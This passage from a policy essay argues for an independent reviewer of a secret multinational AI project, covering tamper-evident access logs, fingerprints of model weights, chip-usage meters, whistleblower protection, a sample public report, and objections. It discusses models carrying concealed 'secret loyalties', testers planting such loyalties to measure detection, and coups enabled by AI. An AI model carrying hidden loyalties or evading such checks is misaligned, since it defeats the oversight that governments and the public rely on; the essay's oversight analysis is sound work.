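A bigger sample cannot make up for missing records, so the project's managers must not be able to edit the log or switch it off. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Several member states could hold copies of the log. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly suggests taking a fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people could later check whether anyone had tampered with the weights.

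Fingerprints can expose a change to a log entry, but not a use that the system never logged. The reviewer needs another source to detect unlogged use, such as meters that measure how much work the chips have done. If the chips ran for 1,000 hours and the log accounts for only 900, somebody has to explain the other 100. The meters would still miss a stolen copy of the AI running on computers outside the project.

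People who work there might know about such a copy. They can also make sampling far more efficient. If an engineer tells the reviewer that the misuse happens at night, and the 500 night-time records include all 20 improper ones, a random check of 200 of those 500 is almost certain to find some. Staff will speak up only if they feel safe. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a "surrogate" argue a worried employee's case so the employee can stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using the US government's existing channels for dissent. In a joint project, the treaty would also have to protect staff from prosecution or dismissal by any member for talking to the reviewer.

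The reviewer should be able to enter any of the project's buildings and question staff without notice. An inquiry into improper access can otherwise be slow, as a document from the House Intelligence Committee (2026) shows. In June 2021 a contractor for the American intelligence agencies searched the security profiles of 159 people without authorisation. The profiles included personal histories and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign spy choose whom to recruit. The agencies' inspector general had to wait 16 months, while coordinating with the FBI, before interviewing the contractor, who then stayed in the intelligence community for another 15 months. A criminal investigation can justify some delay, but an AI project might replace its most capable model several times in 16 months.

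### What the public could read

After a year with the larger check, the open report might contain these three sentences:

> We examined a random 15% of the year's access records and found three cases in which staff had used a model without permission. The project completed every safety review its rules required, but finished one after the work it was supposed to approve had begun. Member states withheld some passages of this report, including one that shows the late review to be more serious than it may appear here.

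A rival would learn nothing from this about what the model can do or how the project built it. A member of the public would learn that the project had broken a safety rule and that there were probably about 20 improper uses that year, since three turned up in 15% of the records. The report gives the percentage of records checked, not the number, because the number would show how heavily the project was using its models. It also leaves out how many safety reviews took place, since a rival might use that to estimate how fast the work was going.

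The first sentence does not say which country's staff were responsible. That country would probably veto a sentence that named it, and the others might agree to leave the name out to keep the project together. The closed report should name the country, so that legislators in every member country could ask their governments what they had done in response.

### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a reviewer is that the members would want one for their own sake. MI5 gains little from an inspection that goes badly, but every government in a joint project would fear that another was cheating. Forethought expects participating countries to demand checks for this reason. A reviewer could tell all of them that nobody had made a secret copy, without giving any of them a right to search the others' agencies. A public report would then take fairly little extra effort, since the members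 would need the reviewer anyway. Without a reviewer, voters would have only the word of governments that shared an interest in saying all was well.

A reviewer would do less to reassure rivals. China would have little reason to believe a person the United States and its allies had chosen, cleared and paid. It might take more notice of evidence it could check for itself, such as the size of a data centre.

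A reviewer might make the project more dangerous by falsely reassuring people. If inspectors found no concealed loyalty, voters would hear that the model was safe, even though the search might not have been good enough to find one. The Agent X case showed this danger with a much simpler question about some telephone calls. But the project could measure how good the search was. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that a team of testers try to insert secret loyalties under realistic conditions. If the testers planted ten and the reviewer found six, the project could publish that result in the open report, and readers would know how much to trust a clean result. The test would still provide little evidence about whether the reviewer could find loyalties hidden by methods the testers had not thought of.

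The reviewer might also leak. Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of involving more countries, and a technical team that could examine weights and training data would be a prime target for spies. The team could reduce the risk by working only on the project's premises and taking no files away. In some cases, the team might question an AI system that had read the sensitive data but could not repeat it, an approach *AI-Enabled Coups* mentions. A few dozen inspectors would also add little to the risk from the hundreds of engineers already trusted with the project's secrets, so the risk of leaks alone is not a good enough reason for a government to refuse a reviewer.

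The objection that the most powerful member would capture the office is harder to answer. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions in any allied project, after consulting the others. CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026) argues that the alliance has become brittle because its members depend so heavily on an unpredictable United States. It reports that in 2025 Canada faced a threat of expulsion for resisting American tariffs. A Canadian or British government in that position might not risk a quarrel over a reviewer's access to an American data centre.

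The other members would need leverage, and Forethought's plan for split weights could provide it, because no one could decrypt a model without the consent of six founders. The treaty could forbid the founders to consent until the reviewer had certified that the project was granting full access. This would work best before a model was in use, because once a decrypted copy was running on American soil, the United States might be able to keep it. The remaining protection would then be the kill switches and the allies' control of much of the chip supply.

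The most fundamental objection is that such a project should not be secret, or should not exist. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a single project makes it easier for a small group to seize power and harder for outsiders to check its work, and advises against centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an alternative to plans modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. Someone who prefers a more open approach could see a respected reviewer as a way to make an unacceptable project look legitimate.

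Supporters can rightly answer that governments might start a secret project whether or not anyone approves, and that it would be worse without a reviewer. But this does not help a parliament still deciding whether to join. Lord Shackleton could not question whether Britain needed its terrorism laws, and the treaty should not restrict its reviewer in that way. It should let the reviewer say that the project is keeping too much secret or should stop, and require every member's parliament to vote again on taking part if the reviewer says either.
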